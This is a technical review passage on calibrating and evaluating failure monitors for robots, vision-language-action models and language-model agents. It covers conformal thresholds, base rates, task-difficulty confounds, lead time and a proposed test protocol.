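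A person's judgement can define which states are hazardous. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a robot and stop each run when it first looked unsafe. Their monitor raises an alarm if the robot's current state is too close to any state in which those runs stopped. In one simulation, a drone crashed in 52% of its flights without the monitor. After the researchers calibrated the monitor on 25 unsafe flights, with a permitted miss rate of 20%, the drone flew 50 more times with it and had no collisions. Conventional planning software controlled this drone, but the method makes no assumptions about the policy, so it would also work for one trained by reinforcement learning.

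The same procedure can limit false alarms instead. The developer takes the highest score from each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of these scores. A new successful run then has a 5% chance of exceeding it. Most robot monitors use this version, which does not guarantee a limit on missed failures.

Calibrating the threshold on single steps rather than whole runs can allow many warnings per run. Mahato and Ren set their threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step scores, so 5% of the steps in ordinary runs were above it by design. A warning was active in only 2.6% of steps, but a run has hundreds of steps, so the probe raised 3.32 warnings per run. If a run lasted 20 seconds, that would be about 600 warnings an hour.

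### What the 5% means

The promised miss rate is an average over all the sets of 99 hazards that the developer might have collected, so the true rate for one particular set can be higher. Feldman and colleagues note that the true rate for a single set follows a known distribution when the examples are independent. Under that distribution, with 99 hazards and a 5% target, the true miss rate is between about 2% and 9% for nine out of ten sets.

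Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that this hardly matters to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but does matter to a company with a large fleet. If the lighting in a warehouse changes, every robot's monitor may miss the same hazard on the same day.

An average miss rate can also hide a type of hazard that the monitor nearly always misses, as with the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze. A developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each type, but then needs at least 19 examples of each to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%.

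### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if new hazards resemble the old ones. Moving the robot to a new setting can break it, and so can retraining the policy, because the new policy may fail in other ways and produce different activations. After retraining, the developer has to collect new examples of hazards, just as an Atari agent needs a new table of safety margins.

Interventions also break the guarantee by keeping high-scoring hazards out of the log. If the threshold is 0.4 and operators prevent every hazard that triggers an alarm, the log contains only hazards that scored below 0.4. A developer who recalibrates on 99 of these will set the threshold far too low, and false alarms will become much more common.

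An intervention also leads the robot into situations that it would not have reached alone, which can make the monitor less accurate. With a partly blocked view, Mahato and Ren's best probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 in runs where nobody acted on its warnings. The AUROC fell to 0.815 when each warning briefly replaced OpenVLA's action with a dummy action, and to 0.740 when the robot repeated its last action instead.

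Adaptive conformal calibration adjusts the threshold as results come in, much as Cao and Bansal's filter adjusts its error radius. For a 5% miss rate, the system could lower the threshold by 19 small steps after each missed hazard and raise it by one step after each hazard it catches. The filter can measure an error at every step, but hazards are much rarer, so the system would adapt slowly and would have to miss some hazards to calibrate the threshold. If an operator steps in after an alarm, the system also can't determine whether the alarm was false.

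### When failures are rare

Even a correctly calibrated alarm can be wrong most of the time. Let p be the share of runs that fail, t the share of failures flagged in time and f the share of successes with a false alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the share of these alarms that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

At one threshold, Rogers and colleagues' OpenVLA monitor had t = 55% and f = 25%. The table applies these rates to 2,000 runs and leaves out alarms that come too late.

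| Runs that fail | Failures flagged in time | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 of 1,000 | 250 of 1,000 | 69% |
| 5% | 55 of 100 | 475 of 1,900 | 10% |
| 1% | 11 of 20 | 495 of 1,980 | 2% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows. Researchers usually test on data in which about half the runs fail, so alarms that are right seven times in ten there may be right one time in ten on a robot that rarely fails. For half of the alarms to be right at a 5% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 25% to about 3%.

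Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula to tell operators how far to trust an alarm. In one of their settings, at least 35% of failures trigger an alarm in time and at most 20% of successes trigger one, so at least 71% of alarms are right. That figure assumes 58% of runs fail, as in their calibration data. If 5% of runs failed, the same two limits would guarantee only that at least 8% of alarms are right.

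### The task-difficulty trap

A monitor can have a high AUROC without detecting anything specific to the current run. OpenVLA succeeded in 12% of runs at putting two moka pots on a stove and 80% at putting a book in a caddy. Suppose a robot attempts each task 100 times with these success rates. A monitor whose score depends only on the task gives every moka pot run a failure score of 0.88 and every book run 0.20.

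The 108 failures and 92 successes form 9,936 pairs of one failure and one success. In 7,040 pairs, the failure is with the pots and the success is with the book, and the failure scores higher. In 2,656 pairs, both runs are the same task, so the scores are equal and each pair counts as half. In the other 240, the failure scores lower. The AUROC is (7,040 + 1,328) / 9,936, or 0.84. An operator watching the robot pick up a moka pot would learn nothing from this monitor, because its score is the same whether that attempt is going well or badly.

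In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (October 2026), Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues measured how much this matters for language-model agents, most of which were fixing software. Their data contain repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. The within-task test compares a failure only with successes from the same model and task. The overall score is the average of the tasks' AUROCs, weighted by the number of failure-success pairs in each task. In the robot example, the pots have 1,056 pairs and the book has 1,600, so a monitor with an AUROC of 0.60 on the pots and 0.70 on the book would have a within-task score of 0.66.

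The table gives results for about 80,000 runs by three models. The last two rows include only runs that lasted that long.

| Information used | AUROC, all runs pooled | AUROC within task |
|---|---|---|
| Only how often the model fails the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns of the run | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The predictor that ignored the current run had by far the best pooled score. Because there are so many tasks, fewer than 0.1% of the pairs compare two runs of the same task, so the pooled score hardly depends on whether a monitor can tell such runs apart.

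In one collection of agent runs, outcomes became easier to predict as the runs went on. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In another collection, from a stronger model, it stayed at about 0.50 even after 20 turns. Across 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict for the more capable ones. If the same is true of robots, a monitor may become worse at predicting failures as the robot's policy improves.

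Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also simulated stopping unpromising runs to save computation for other tasks, but the five-turn monitor they tested did not increase the number of tasks solved. In one collection, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 for stopping runs to help, while early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. These figures don't apply to physical harm, where preventing one accident may be worth many needless stops.

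Robot monitors have the same problem. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) tested monitors on runs with redirected instructions. A baseline that used only the pair of tasks involved and the elapsed time had an AUROC of 0.96 over all runs. Within a pair, its AUROC dropped to 0.76, compared with 0.88 for a probe of the model's activations. The baseline had an advantage because it was fitted to the same runs, but even so, the difference could be due to chance. A probe that used only images and text did about as well as the activation probe. Since elapsed time still gave the baseline an AUROC of 0.76 within a pair, comparing runs of the same task isn't enough to remove its effect. The runs also have to be compared at the same time step.

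The monitor must make its prediction at a time step that it could identify during the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor that made its prediction 25% of the way through each run. Its AUROC was 0.630, compared with 0.566 when it predicted at a fixed turn after seeing about as much of the run. The 25% point can't be known until the run ends because it depends on the run's final length, which alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.614.

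### Measuring lead time

Many failed runs end because time runs out, often long after the robot has lost its last chance to succeed. Suppose a robot knocks a pot out of reach at step 200, the alarm sounds at step 260 and the run ends at step 520. The alarm is 260 steps early if measured from the end of the run, but it came 60 steps after the robot could no longer succeed.

Mahato and Ren took the failure time to be the first dropped object, wrong grasp or stall that their software detected. If it detected none, they used the end of the run, which they acknowledge may come well after recovery became impossible. Their results also show why a long lead time can be misleading. With dummy actions after each warning, their best probe warned 182 steps before the failure time on average, and a cruder one warned 375 steps before it, though the cruder probe had an AUROC of only 0.612, against 0.815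 for the better one. Lead time means little without the false-alarm rate, because an alarm that sounds at the first step of every run would have the longest lead time.

Calibration can account for the deadline. For each of the 99 held-out failures, the developer records the highest score before the point of no return, then sets the threshold to the fifth-lowest of these scores. On average, at least 95% of similar failures will then trigger an alarm while the run can still be saved. Without this change, the guarantee may include alarms that sound only at the moment of the crash. For human labels, Feldman and colleagues similarly suggest marking a state several steps before the failure as the unsafe one.

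If the operator needs five seconds to respond and the robot takes 20 steps per second, the scores should stop another 100 steps earlier. Failures that become unavoidable within the first five seconds should still count as missed, because leaving them out would make the monitor look better than it is.

### Limiting late warnings and false alarms together

In their November 2026 work on calibrated latent probing, Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on both kinds of error. They monitored two VLAs fine-tuned on demonstrations, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, and used an AI model, Gemini, to mark the failure times on video. They counted an alarm as early only if it came by the failure time. This is stricter than counting back from the end of the run, but the alarm may still come too late to prevent the failure.

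Their main measure is the share of failures caught early, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random would score about 20% at most. The table compares their probe with the two versions of *SAFE*.

| Test | Probe, familiar tasks | Probe, new tasks | *SAFE*, recurrent, new tasks | *SAFE*, simple, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, π0.5 | 75% | 48% | 35% | 40% |
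| Household tasks, GR00T | 71% | 47% | 51% | 39% |
| Larger task set, new tasks | 68% | 40% | 40% | 42% |
| Larger task set, new combinations | 67% | 47% | 41% | 46% |
| Larger task set, new skills | 68% | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| Real robot arm | 48% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The probe's score was 30 to 46% lower on new tasks than on familiar ones. Its clearest advantage was on skills it had not been trained on, such as stacking. On new tasks with the real arm, all three monitors did about as well as random alarms. Label timing matters there too, because when the researchers moved every failure time one second later, the recurrent version of *SAFE* overtook the probe.

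They set the threshold with a method called Learn-then-Test. For each candidate threshold, it computes how likely the calibration results would be if that threshold broke one of the two limits. It accepts only thresholds for which those results would be very unlikely, and if there are none, it returns no threshold. The guarantee then holds with 90% confidence for the chosen threshold itself, which is stronger than a guarantee about an average but requires more data. For a threshold fixed in advance, 90% confidence in a miss rate below 5% requires 45 hazards with no misses, whereas ordinary conformal calibration can work with 19 hazards.

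The researchers tested this on the larger task set, using 14 different splits of the data. The table gives the results for a false-alarm limit of 20%. Learn-then-Test also had to catch at least 35% of failures early.

| Result | Learn-then-Test | Ordinary conformal calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions with a threshold | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| False-alarm limit held, familiar tasks | 100% | 57% |
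| False-alarm limit held, new tasks | 71% | 21% |
| Average false-alarm rate, familiar tasks | 10% | 19% |
| Average false-alarm rate, new tasks | 16% | 37% |
| Failures caught early, new tasks | 37% | 62% |

Podolinsky and colleagues argue that the ordinary method can give a false sense of safety. On familiar tasks, however, it met its guarantee, with a false-alarm rate that averaged 19% and was sometimes above the limit and sometimes below. It failed on new tasks, where the rate averaged 37%. Learn-then-Test stayed within its limits more often, partly because it chose stricter thresholds, which also caught fewer failures. Its results cover only the seven divisions where it found a threshold, which may have been the easier ones. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, it found no threshold in any division.

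### Changed cameras, objects and instructions

An unfamiliar scene or instruction can change a monitor's scores without making the robot fail. *VLA-Scope* describes 1,400 simulated OpenVLA runs with changes such as a moved camera, different lighting or a reworded instruction. The robot still succeeded in 751 of them. A detector recognised 85% of the changed scenes from the first image and instruction, so using it as an alarm would probably have stopped hundreds of successful runs.

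A second model in the same work predicts failure from the type of change, the robot's movements and the VLA's activations. After 60 movements, its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.850 with the activations and 0.791 without them. These scores pool ten tasks and seven types of change, so they may partly reflect the model recognising which combinations of task and change are hard.

Monitors can also overfit to one kind of disturbance. Mahato and Ren trained their probe on runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. When they shifted the image instead, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689. Even the 0.972 does not measure performance on new runs, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren also altered the image's colours, but this caused no failures in 100 runs, so they could not use those runs to test the probe.

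One remedy is to include such changes in the monitor's training and calibration data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added distracting objects and reworded instructions, ran the VLA again with these changes, and used the new runs to train and calibrate a *SAFE* monitor. The table gives F1 scores, starting with those of an alarm that sounds in every run.

| Test | Alarm in every run | *SAFE* | *SAFE* with changed conditions |
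|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The extra runs helped in every test. But for π0 on the real robot, both monitors had lower F1 scores than an alarm that always sounds. Such an alarm scores well on F1 when most runs fail, as about 58% did here. The scores are also averages over nine threshold settings, including very lenient ones, so they don't show how well the monitor would work at a threshold an operator would choose.

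### A test protocol

No published test of a robot or game monitor covered in the earlier sections includes all of the following steps.

1. Define harm and task failure separately before collecting data, and estimate the point of no return for each kind of harm. In a simulator, this means restarting from saved states with the backup policy or person that will respond to the alarm.
2. Keep whole tasks out of training and calibration. For familiar tasks, use new starting positions and random seeds. Report the two results separately, because a threshold that holds on familiar tasks may not hold on new ones.
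3. Compare failures with successes on the same task at the same time step, and give this score beside the pooled AUROC.
4. Run simple baselines on the same data. These should include elapsed time, the task's past failure rate and, for a reinforcement learning agent, the critic's value estimate. A probe should also compete with a model that uses only the camera images.
5. Fix the threshold on separate runs, then report false alarms per hour of normal operation. A robot that makes 60 one-minute attempts an hour and succeeds in 57 would raise about 14 false alarms an hour at a false-alarm rate of 25%.
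6. Report the share of all harmful runs in which the alarm left enough time to respond, with the typical lead time before the point of no return.
7. Let the alarm trigger its intervention in a randomly chosen half of the runs, record it silently in the other half, and count the harm in both.

The last step is necessary because intervening can itself do harm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasudev and colleagues in which a model predicted failures well on recorded runs. Acting on its predictions, however, could lower an agent's success rate by disrupting runs that would have succeeded. Podolinsky and colleagues show examples in which pausing and redirecting a robot rescued a run, but they did not test systematically how often this works.

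Suppose 5% of runs end in harm, the alarm flags 55% of these in time, and the intervention prevents the harm in 80% of the flagged cases. The share of harmful runs then falls from 5% to 2.8%. With a false-alarm rate of 25%, the alarm also needlessly interrupts the robot in about 24% of all runs. If more than about one in eleven of these interruptions causes harm, for instance because the robot drops what it is holding, the alarm causes more harm than it prevents.

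Detecting a fall from 5% to 2.8% reliably would take about 1,200 runs in each half. That is easy in a simulator but slow on a real robot. On a real robot, researchers can use foam blocks or empty cups so that failures in the silent half don't injure anyone. The developer can also use the silent half for the next calibration, which needs runs that no intervention has altered.
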